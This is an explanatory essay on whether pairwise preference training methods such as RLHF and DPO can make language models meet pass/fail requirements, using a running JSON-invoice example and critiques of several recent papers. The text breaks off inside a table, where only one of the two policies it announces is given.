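# Can Pairwise Preference Training Enforce Pass/Fail Correctness?

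## Pairwise preferences and pass/fail requirements

Preference training methods adjust a generative model, such as a large language model, using judgements that one output is better than another. They suit work that has no single correct answer, such as a poem, a summary or a tactful reply. As Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture on language-model training, "Preferences are what we reach for when there is no right answer." Comparing answers also takes less skill than writing them, because people can often tell which of two answers is better even if they couldn't write the better one themselves.

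Many outputs, however, must meet a pass/fail requirement. Accounting software can either read an invoice file or not, and a nearly readable file is as useless as a blank one. Similarly, a compiler either accepts a program or rejects it. Developers train models for this kind of work too, often with the same preference methods, so it matters how well comparisons between outputs can train a model to meet such requirements.

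### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens already written, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the output ends. The probability of a whole output $y$, made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

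$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that selects actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey that also covers language-model methods, treats each token as one action. Training changes the model's parameters, $\theta$, and therefore its distribution over possible outputs, $\pi_\theta$.

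The product matters for pass/fail work because small risks accumulate. If each token in a 200-token file has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a fatal error, about 18% of such files will contain at least one.

### Hard constraints

A hard constraint is a requirement that an output either passes or fails, with no credit for coming close. Formally it is a function of the prompt and the output:

$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ meets the requirement} \\ 0 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

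An output is valid if $v = 1$ and invalid if $v = 0$. The invalidity rate is the share of a model's outputs that are invalid. For a single prompt, it equals the total probability the model assigns to invalid outputs.

Some examples:

- A data record in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, must match a schema, which lists the fields a record has to contain and the type of each.
- A program must pass its tests.
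- A CAD program (code that builds a three-dimensional part in computer-aided design software) must run and produce a closed solid, since a workshop cannot make a part out of surfaces that fail to meet.
- A formal proof must get through a proof checker, which inspects every step.

Setting a threshold can also turn a graded quantity into a hard constraint. Wu and colleagues mention image segmentation, where a system outlines an object in a picture and passes if the overlap with the true outline reaches 0.9.

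In our running example, a shop assistant asks a model to record the sale of three boxes of paper, at 12 euros each, to Marta Ruiz. The answer must be a JSON invoice with a customer name, a list of items (each with a name, quantity and unit price) and a total. The model produces four candidate answers.

| | Output | $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | `{"customer": "Marta Ruiz", "items": [{"name": "Paper, box", "quantity": 3, "unit_price": 12}], "total": 36}` | 1 |
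| B | The same sale, but with three separate items of one box each and the customer as `"RUIZ marta"` | 1 |
| C | Identical to A, except that the final closing brace is missing | 0 |
| D | "Marta Ruiz owes 36 euros for three boxes of paper." | 0 |

A is valid and well filled in. B is clumsy, but the accounting software will load it. The software will reject both C and D, although a one-character fix would make C the best answer of the four.

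### What a preference pair records

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two outputs, one labelled chosen and one rejected. The usual notation is $(x, y_w, y_l)$, with $w$ for the winner and $l$ for the loser. Labelers often rank several outputs at once, and the developer then splits the ranking into pairs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to build the data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Their labelers ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

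A labeler who ranks the invoices A, B, C, D supplies six pairs. Four of them (A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D) rank a valid output above an invalid one. The fifth, A over B, compares two valid outputs. The sixth, C over D, is a both-invalid pair, in which the chosen and rejected outputs both fail.

That sixth pair doesn't record that C fails. It has the same form as A over B, so a training program that receives both can't distinguish a comparison of two usable files from a comparison of two useless ones. The four pairs that compare a valid file with an invalid one don't record that difference either, but they do rank the valid file higher. Any argument that preference training can produce validity has to rest largely on pairs like these.

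How often both outputs in a pair are invalid depends on how often the model fails. In the standard recipe, a developer draws both outputs from the model under training, so if the model fails a prompt half the time, a quarter of the pairs for that prompt will be both-invalid. If it fails 90% of the time, 81% will be. Both-invalid pairs are therefore most common on difficult tasks, where validity most needs improving.

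Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the chosen answer is often just the better of those shown, perhaps only "less incorrect", and that in some comparisons every answer is wrong. Lambert holds that models can still learn from such comparisons if the labels are good. That is plausible for C over D, since C is at least an attempt at JSON, but a model can learn to produce answers like C without learning to produce a valid invoice.

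The labels are also uncertain. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A missing brace at the end of a long line is easy to overlook, and a hurried labeler might well rank C above B. Training on that pair would reward the invalid file over the valid one.

Some developers avoid the difficulty by building pairs automatically. Lambert describes prompting a model twice, once with an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase" and once without it, and using the answer that follows the instruction as the chosen one. Code can check whether an answer follows the instruction, so people don't have to label the pairs, and every pair can contain one pass and one fail. The developer knows which answer passes and which fails, but the training data records only which one is preferred.

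### From pairs to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a developer needs a rule that connects them to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a score $r(x, y)$ and assumes that the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

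The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, a two-point lead to 88% and a three-point lead to 95%. In practice, the developer starts with the comparisons and looks for the scores that make them most probable.

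If invoices A, B, C and D have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the model assigns a 73% chance that A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to D. The step from B to C gets the same probability as the other two, even though that is where the accounting software stops working.

Real data could produce a wider gap between B and C if labelers nearly all preferred B. But the width of a gap reflects how reliably labelers prefer one output to the other, not whether one is valid and the other isn't. Everyone can see that C looks more like an invoice file than D does, but some labelers will miss the brace error in C, so they will split over B and C. The fitted scores would then show a larger gap between C and D, which are both invalid, than between C and the valid B. No particular score means "passes", because adding the same amount to all four scores changes none of the probabilities.

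### The reward-model route

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the scores in two stages. It begins with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. In the first stage they train a separate network, the reward model $r_\phi$ (with parameters $\phi$), to give each output a score. Training minimises this loss over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs:

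$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}} \big[ \log \sigma\big( r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l) \big) \big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The loss depends only on the chosen output's score minus the rejected output's score, and it falls as this difference grows.

In the second stage the language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. The objective is

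$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta} \big[ r_\phi(x, y) \big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[ \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \big]$$

The first term is the average score of the model's own outputs, and the second is a penalty for drifting from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model may also collapse onto a few high-scoring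 answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big( \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x, y) \Big)$$

Under the best policy $\pi^*$, the probability of each output is its starting probability times a factor that grows with its score, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the four invoices were the only possible outputs, with the scores above and invented starting probabilities.

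| Output | Score | Reference policy | Optimum, $\beta = 2$ | Optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 20% | 37% | 81% |
| B | 2 | 30% | 34% | 16% |
| C | 1 | 30% | 21% | 2.2% |
| D | 0 | 20% | 8% | 0.2% |
| Invalidity rate | | 50% | 29% | 2.4% |

The invalidity rate drops sharply, even though no score records whether an output is valid, because the ranking happens to place both valid outputs above both invalid ones. If the labeler had missed the brace and ranked C second, much of the probability that now goes to B would have gone to C.

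### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues got there by rearranging the solution above so that the score stands alone:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

An output's score is thus, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, a measure of how much more probable the trained model makes it than the reference policy did. $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute for a real language model, since it sums over every possible output. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, and when one score is subtracted from another for the same prompt, the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains of the score, with the model in training in place of the optimum, is

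$$s_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss puts this quantity where the reward model's score stood before, and so acts on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}} \big[ \log \sigma\big( s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l) \big) \big]$$

For each pair, the loss compares how much training has raised the probability of the chosen output, relative to the reference policy, with how much it has raised that of the rejected one. The loss falls as that gap widens. Each update pushes the chosen output's probability up and the rejected output's down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. For the pair C over D, the update raises the probability of C, a file with a missing brace.

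The coefficient $\beta$ has the same role as before, although it no longer multiplies a visible penalty. With $\beta = 1$, for the formula to give the labelled preference a probability of 90%, training must multiply the odds of the preferred output over the other by 9, relative to the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the required factor is about 3.5 billion. This is less extreme than it seems, because these are probabilities of whole outputs, and a modest change at each of a hundred tokens multiplies up to that factor. But a small $\beta$ does leave the model much freer to move. In a typical configuration, described in *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model for the video company Bilibili in a single pass over more than 100,000 pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$.

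The original evidence for DPO came from tasks where quality is a matter of degree: the sentiment of film reviews, summaries of forum posts, and dialogue. On summaries, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO beat human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the reinforcement-learning method, as judged by GPT-4. A win rate is a sensible measure for summaries, but for invoices, like the training pairs, it would not show whether the output is correct. A model that always wrote C would win every comparison with a model that always wrote D.

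### Three meanings of "enforce"

Whether preference training can enforce a hard constraint depends on what "enforce" means, and the word has at least three meanings here.

The weakest form of enforcement is lowering the invalidity rate, so that the model fails less often. Preference training can do this in some settings. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers mark, yes or no, whether an output satisfied an explicit constraint in the instruction, such as a limit of two paragraphs. InstructGPT satisfied these constraints more often than GPT-3, even though the reward model's loss used only comparisons between outputs, not these labels. Li and colleagues also count length control among DPO's successes and report a modest overall gain on instruction following.

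In a stronger sense, enforcing correctness means making the invalidity rate negligible on a test set. This claim is statistical, so its strength depends on the size of the test. If a model produces 1,000 invoices without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. At a million invoices a day, that could mean 3,000 invalid invoices. The estimate also assumes that future requests resemble the test set.

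In the strongest sense, enforcing correctness means guaranteeing that no invalid output is delivered. The whole system around the model must meet this guarantee, and it may do so by returning an error instead of an invoice. Developers pursue the guarantee with verifiers and constrained decoding. A verifier is a program or model that labels a single output pass or fail, such as a compiler, a test suite or a proof checker. A system can use one to hold back failed outputs, and developers can also turn its labels into a reward for reinforcement learning. Constrained decoding works while the model is writing, and at each step blocks every token that would make a valid output impossible. In the invoice example, it would stop the model from ending its output where C ends, because a brace is still open.

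OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) illustrates the difference between reducing invalid outputs and eliminating them. On its own benchmark of complex JSON schemas, OpenAI found that an older GPT-4 model scored below 40%, while a newer model trained to understand complicated schemas scored 93%. Roughly one output in fourteen was still unusable. OpenAI judged that too unreliable for developers to build on and added constrained decoding, which raised the score to 100%. OpenAI did not specify how it trained the newer model, so these results don't show what preference pairs in particular can achieve.

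Even then, the company listed exceptions. The model may refuse an unsafe request, and an output that hits its length limit can end before the last brace, producing a file like C. The guarantee also covers only the schema. An invoice that wrongly charges Marta Ruiz 63 euros for her three boxes of paper still passes because every field is in place.

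## Theory: what a pairwise objective can represent

Mathematics partly determines how far preference pairs can reduce the invalidity rate. However large the dataset is, pairs cannot establish the score at which outputs start to pass, and the standard training objective leaves some probability on invalid outputs for any finite scores.

### Pairs do not fix the zero point

Take any scores $r(x, y)$ and add a constant $c(x)$, which can differ between prompts but is the same for every output to one prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula the constant cancels:

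$$\sigma\big([r(x, y_1) + c(x)] - [r(x, y_2) + c(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the preference probabilities or the training loss. The original scores therefore cannot fit the data better than the shifted ones, however many pairs are used.

Suppose two invoices for one prompt score 6 and 5, and two invoices for another prompt score −5 and −6. In both cases the model gives the first invoice a 73% chance of being preferred. The pairs are equally consistent with the first two invoices being good and the last two bad, or the reverse. A developer who delivered only invoices with positive scores would be relying on a number that the data did not determine.

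Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove that a neural reward model, given enough comparisons, converges to the true reward up to an additive constant. They argue that a reward model only has to get the order right, since any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the best output the same. A correct order is enough for a system that writes ten programs and delivers the highest-scoring one. But if all ten fail, the system will still deliver one of them.

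Sun and colleagues also recommend comparing answers to different prompts, which would leave one unknown constant for the whole dataset instead of one per prompt. The developer would still need some absolute information to find the passing score, such as pass/fail labels or an outside option that lets annotators reject every answer.

A common way of making pairs shows how little the scores can have to do with validity. The developer samples $N$ outputs, takes the best as the chosen one and pairs it with a weaker one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derive the score that Bradley-Terry training recovers when the rejected output is a separate draw from the same model. With no ties in quality, their result amounts to

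$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{F(x, y)^N - F^-(x, y)^N}{F(x, y) - F^-(x, y)} + c(x)$$

Here $F$ is the probability that a random draw is no better than $y$, and $F^-$ is the probability that the draw is strictly worse. The formula depends on $y$ only through its rank among the model's outputs.

With $N = 4$, $c = 0$ and the earlier starting probabilities for the four invoices (20%, 30%, 30% and 20%), A scores 1.08, B 0.15, C −1.59 and D −4.83. The widest gap is between C and D, which are both invalid. If the model's four possible answers to a harder prompt had the same probabilities but were all invalid, the best would also score 1.08. Developers more often pick the rejected output at random from the rest of the batch. Pukdee and colleagues show that the scores then approach the same formula as $N$ grows, provided training keeps them bounded.

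### The odds of an invalid output

The unknown constant does not affect which policy is optimal. Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies $e^{r/\beta}$ by the same factor for every output, and dividing by the normalising term $Z(x)$ cancels that factor. Generation depends on the size of the reward gap between valid and invalid outputs, and the formula for the optimal policy gives the effect of a gap of a given size.

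The formula itself takes one step to derive. For a single prompt, write $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} / Z$. Substituting this into the RLHF objective gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big]$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. The derivation does not depend on where the scores came from.

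Now suppose that every valid output scores exactly $g$ points more than every invalid one. Adding up $\pi^*$ over the invalid outputs and dividing by its sum over the valid ones gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{invalid})}{\pi^*(\text{valid})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{invalid})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{valid})} \times e^{-g/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the odds of an invalid output by $e^{-g/\beta}$. If 20% of outputs are invalid before training, the odds are 0.25. With a gap of $g = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, which leaves about 3.3% of outputs invalid. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{-10}$, which leaves about 0.001% invalid. For a system producing a million invoices a day, these rates amount to roughly 33,000 and 11 invalid invoices a day, respectively.

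The starting point matters a great deal, because training multiplies the odds instead of resetting them:

| Invalid under the reference policy | Optimum, gap 1, $\beta = 0.5$ | Optimum, gap 1, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 55% | 0.04% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 31% |

A few prompts that the reference policy almost always fails can therefore account for nearly all the remaining failures.

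The rate of invalid outputs never reaches zero. A language model computes token probabilities with the softmax function, which makes them all positive, so the reference policy gives every invalid output a positive probability. That probability stays positive when multiplied by a positive factor.

Real scores vary within each group. If the worst valid output scores $g$ higher than the best invalid one, the formula becomes an upper bound on the odds of an invalid output. If an invalid output scores above some valid ones, there is no such bound. As $\beta$ shrinks, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring output, so lowering $\beta$ is safe only if that output is valid. If a labeler overlooked the missing brace and ranked C first, a small $\beta$ would make the model write C nearly every time.

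### Limits of the argument

The gap of 1 was an assumption, and in practice the gap depends largely on label quality. A gap of 1 corresponds to labelers who pick the valid output only 73% of the time. If labelers pick the invalid output with probability $\varepsilon$, the fitted gap is $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, and the odds of an invalid output are multiplied by $\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta}$. At a 5% error rate and $\beta = 0.5$, a 20% invalidity rate would fall to 0.07%.

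A compiler or schema checker that builds the pairs automatically can avoid such errors. The fitted gap then has no finite best value. Pukdee and colleagues point out that with noiseless labels and unbounded scores, training can always reduce the loss by widening the gap. The odds then fall towards zero for as long as training continues, so it matters little in practice that they never reach it. But this applies only to outputs that the pairs cover, and training can also move probability onto outputs that appear in no pair.

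Very large score gaps are also hard to estimate. Winning 99% of comparisons corresponds to a gap of 4.6 and winning 99.9% to a gap of 6.9, so a tiny error in the probability becomes a large error in the score. Sun and colleagues therefore advise comparing outputs that are fairly close in reward. Pairs like A and D are easy to label, but their score difference is the hardest to estimate from the data.

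An invalid output with a small positive probability, such as 0.001%, may never appear under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. But if greedy decoding produces an invalid output for a prompt, it will fail on that prompt every time.

Replacing the pairs with a verifier reward doesn't guarantee valid outputs either. If the reward is 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one, the reward gap is 1, and the optimum at the same $\beta$ is the one in the table. Without the penalty, an optimal model would never produce an invalid output, but a softmax model can only approach that optimum.

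A verifier reward correctly places the gap between valid and invalid outputs. C and D both score 0, so the objective gives no credit for turning one into the other, and every valid output scores one point higher than every invalid one.

### When the optimum still favours the rejected output

The same dependence on the reference policy appears when one looks at a single pair. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, measure how strongly a policy favours the chosen output with a log-ratio:

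$$\delta_\pi = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

A positive value means that the policy gives the chosen output more probability than the rejected one. At the RLHF optimum,

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)}{\beta}$$

The optimum therefore favours the chosen output only if $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is greater than minus the score gap divided by $\beta$. If the reference policy favours the rejected output more strongly than this allows, the optimum favours it too.

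Suppose the reference policy often omits the last brace, so that invoice C is 20 times as probable as invoice A. Then $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is about −3. With a score gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum is $-3 + 2 = -1$. The optimal model still writes the broken file 2.7 times as often as the valid one, down from 20 times. With $\beta = 0.25$, the optimum would be $+1$, and A would be 2.7 times as probable as C.

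Yang and colleagues call the set of policies with $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} < \delta_\pi < 0$ the "undesirable solution space". Such a policy has improved on the reference but still prefers the rejected output. A developer could not tell this from the DPO loss. In the example, the loss on the pair falls from 0.69 at the start of training to 0.31 at $\delta_\pi = -1$, which looks like ordinary progress.

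With Llama-3-8B-Instruct (an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta) as the reference and $\beta = 0.1$, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in a standard preference dataset violated the condition. The score gap divided by $\beta$ averaged only 0.20, while the reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of about 47. The violation rate is therefore close to the share of pairs on which the reference policy gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one.

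That figure probably overstates the problem, because log-probabilities depend on length. Each extra token lowers a response's probability, so a chosen answer longer than the rejected one tends to have a negative log-ratio even if the model handles both equally well. The log-ratios also depend on the dataset. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) compares two versions of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and finds that reference log-ratios are less spread out and on average closer to zero when the model generates the responses. A given score gap can more easily overcome a negative log-ratio that is closer to zero.

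### Is this a fault of DPO?

Yang and colleagues present the condition as a hidden assumption of DPO. Their main theorem is that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if every pair in the dataset satisfies the condition. They argue that when a pair doesn't, DPO optimises for a relative advantage over the reference policy and can get trapped in the undesirable space.

The paper's equations don't support blaming DPO. The formula that gives −1 in the worked case is the one for the RLHF optimum, so RLHF also ends up preferring the broken invoice. The paper acknowledges this in an appendix but describes it as the optimal trade-off between reward and staying close to the reference. It is hard to see why the same ordering would be a correct trade-off for RLHF but a pathology for DPO.

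The proof that the two objectives diverge also has a gap. It starts from the RLHF optimum and shows that the DPO loss falls when $\delta_\pi$ is raised slightly on the pair that violates the condition. The loss does fall if the dataset always labels the same output as the winner, but then it falls for every pair, including those that satisfy the condition. This step never uses the sign of the log-ratio. The proof that the methods agree when the condition holds relies instead on labels that vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

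If the labels follow the same rule throughout, the disagreement disappears. Let a share $p$ of the labels favour $y_w$, with $p = \sigma(\Delta r)$ for a score gap $\Delta r$, and write $z = \beta(\delta_\pi - \delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The average DPO loss on the pair is

$$-p \log \sigma(z) - (1 - p) \log \sigma(-z)$$

This is smallest where $\sigma(z) = p$, so $z = \Delta r$ and $\delta_\pi = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \Delta r/\beta$. That is the RLHF optimum, whatever its sign. In the worked case, 73% of labels favour A, and both methods give $\delta_\pi = -1$. Yang and colleagues themselves write the DPO optimum in this same form in their later proof about a replacement for DPO.

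If the labels never vary, neither DPO nor the reward model that RLHF would fit to the same labels has a finite optimum. DPO then keeps raising $\delta_\pi$ past zero, which puts the pair in the correct order, if training lasts long enough and the model is flexible enough to fit the pair.

The cause is the anchor to the reference policy, which DPO and RLHF share. Reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 verifier reward also has this anchor when the developer keeps the penalty. With $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = -3$ and $\beta = 0.5$, its optimum is also −1. For hard constraints, this is arguably more serious than the paper's main finding, since switching methods would not fix it.

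### Constrained Preference Optimization

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards a larger $\delta_\pi$ on the training pairs. In the resulting loss, the chosen output must beat the reference log-ratio by an extra margin before the pressure eases:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta(\delta_\pi - \delta_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \gamma\Big(\tfrac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \tfrac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)\Big)\Big]$$

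Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives DPO. The paper proves that if $\gamma$ exceeds a threshold that depends on the dataset, the optimal policy has $\delta_\pi > 0$ on every training pair.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CPO and several alternatives, including SimPO, which doesn't use a reference policy. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a language model to compare answers with a baseline model's. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that code can check.

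| | Starting model | DPO | SimPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate adjusted for length | 13.5% | 25.1% | 25.9% | 26.6% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 19.2% | 28.9% | 30.0% | 32.6% |
| IFEval, strict accuracy | 32.4% | 34.0% | 33.8% | 35.1% |

The gains over DPO are small on two of the three benchmarks, and on Arena-Hard the 90% confidence intervals of CPO and SimPO overlap. On IFEval, the closest of the three to a pass/fail requirement, CPO improved on DPO by about one percentage point and still failed nearly two thirds of the time.

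CPO did much better than DPO when the reference policy was bad. Yang and colleagues deliberately degraded the starting model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then trained it on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 15% to 17%, while CPO's was 24% to 28%. This is good evidence that a stronger push helps when the reference policy favors the rejected answers.

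It is weaker evidence for the theorem. The margin in the loss depends on the inverse probability of a whole response, and a 100-token response with an average probability of 0.5 per token has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Taken literally, the $\gamma = 0.25$ used in the main experiments would require a margin of nearly $10^{30}$. The loss would then push at full strength on every pair, regardless of what the model had already learned. The proof that this loss approximates the constrained objective also requires $\gamma$ to be smaller than $\beta$ times the smallest response probability, and 0.25 is too large for responses of that length at any ordinary $\beta$.

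Even a perfect version of the guarantee would not enforce validity. It would ensure only that the model prefers C, the file with a missing brace, to D, and that A is more probable than C. A model that wrote A 2% of the time, C 1% of the time and other invalid files the remaining 97% would satisfy the guarantee for A over C.

The paper also derives a stricter variant, E-CPOC, which requires a minimum lead on every pair and needs no reward model. E-CPOC has not yet been tested experimentally. Its requirement still compares two outputs, so meeting it does not show whether either one is valid.

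### Premature satisfaction

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, study the same region of policies but ask how fast DPO leaves it. Each pair's influence on a DPO update is proportional to the weight

$$w = \sigma\big(-\beta(\delta_\pi - \delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

The weight is 0.5 at the start of training and shrinks as the policy improves on the reference. With $\beta = 1$, $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = -3$ and $\delta_\pi = -1$, the weight falls to 0.119 even though the model still prefers the rejected output. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. A loss without a reference policy would give the same pair a weight of 0.73.

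This slows training but doesn't stop it, because the update still points in the right direction. The effect depends on $\beta$. At the more usual $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 0.119 only once the log-ratio has risen by 20, so a pair that starts at −3 would cross zero with almost its full weight. But given the spread that Yang and colleagues measured, pairs that start at −20 or below must be common, and training on those pairs slows well before their order is right.

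A better reference policy helps only somewhat. Yuan and colleagues measured log-ratios on UltraFeedback under three reference policies, and even one already trained with SimPO assigned the rejected answer a higher probability in about 45% of pairs. Their fix, HyPO (Hybrid-DPO), replaces $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with zero wherever it is negative and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. In the example, this raises the weight from 0.119 to 0.73.

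After ordinary DPO training, Llama-3-8B gave the chosen answer more probability than the rejected one in only 55.9% of evaluation pairs. HyPO raised this to 60.4% in a matched run. The paper's main result is a 41% average relative improvement over DPO on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but this includes the effects of a better reference policy and an additional fixed margin. In the ablation on Llama-3 models, replacing the negative values alone accounted for roughly half of the gain on AlpacaEval.

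The HyPO paper mentions a limitation that matters for pass/fail work. If a label is wrong and the reference policy correctly favours the other response, HyPO pushes harder than DPO in the wrong direction. Suppose a labeler misses the brace and marks C as better than B, while the reference policy gives B a much higher probability. DPO would ease off after a small move towards C, but HyPO would keep pushing until C was more probable than B. Removing the anchor therefore makes sense when a program produces the labels, but much less so when people label in a hurry.

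### What comparison data can recover

So far, the scores have been taken as given. In practice, training has to infer them from a limited set of comparisons, and the developer's choice of outputs to compare determines which score gaps it can infer. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026; also an ICML paper) identifies two properties that matter. The margin is how far apart the true scores are. Connectivity roughly measures how well the comparisons link the outputs that the developer cares about.

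Connectivity matters for hard constraints. If a dataset compares valid invoices with each other and invalid invoices with each other, but never a valid invoice with an invalid one, it leaves the gap between the two groups' scores undetermined, as a second unknown constant. Adding 100 points to every invalid invoice's score would not change the probability of any observed comparison. A neural reward model would still produce some gap by generalising from features the groups share, but the data would not have determined it. Datasets for difficult tasks approach this situation because most of their pairs contain two invalid outputs and few link the groups.

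Pukdee and colleagues tested the idea by training simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and measuring how accurately they ranked answers from UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback did best, at 82%. SHP, the dataset with the highest connectivity, came second at 78% even though it had the smallest margins. The other two datasets, both safety-oriented, had larger margins than SHP but much lower connectivity, and reached only 74% and 75%. Four datasets are too few to confirm the theory, but the results are consistent with it.

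According to the paper, the Bradley-Terry model fits the data if the chosen and rejected outputs are drawn independently, one from a distribution of better answers and the other from a distribution of worse ones. An output's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often it appears as chosen than as rejected. When the data don't fit the model, training finds the Bradley-Terry approximation that is closest on average over the pairs in the dataset.

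The paper's example of a likely misfit is pairs made by editing. A developer makes such a pair by adding the missing brace to C and pairing the result with C. The pair is attractive because the two files differ only in the character that determines whether the software will load them. The fitted scores may well still rank the repaired file above C. But the repaired file has been compared only with C, so its lead over C is little evidence of how it would score against D or any other invalid file.

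## Theory and small experiments: where training moves probability

The formula for the optimal policy covers every possible output, but the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs in each pair. Since probabilities sum to one, any probability a pair loses goes to outputs outside the pair.

Take the four invoices again, with the same starting probabilities, and train on the single pair A over C with $\beta = 1$. Two very different policies then have the same loss:

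| | A | C | B and D together | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.69 |
| First policy | 40% | 6% | 54% | 0.10 |
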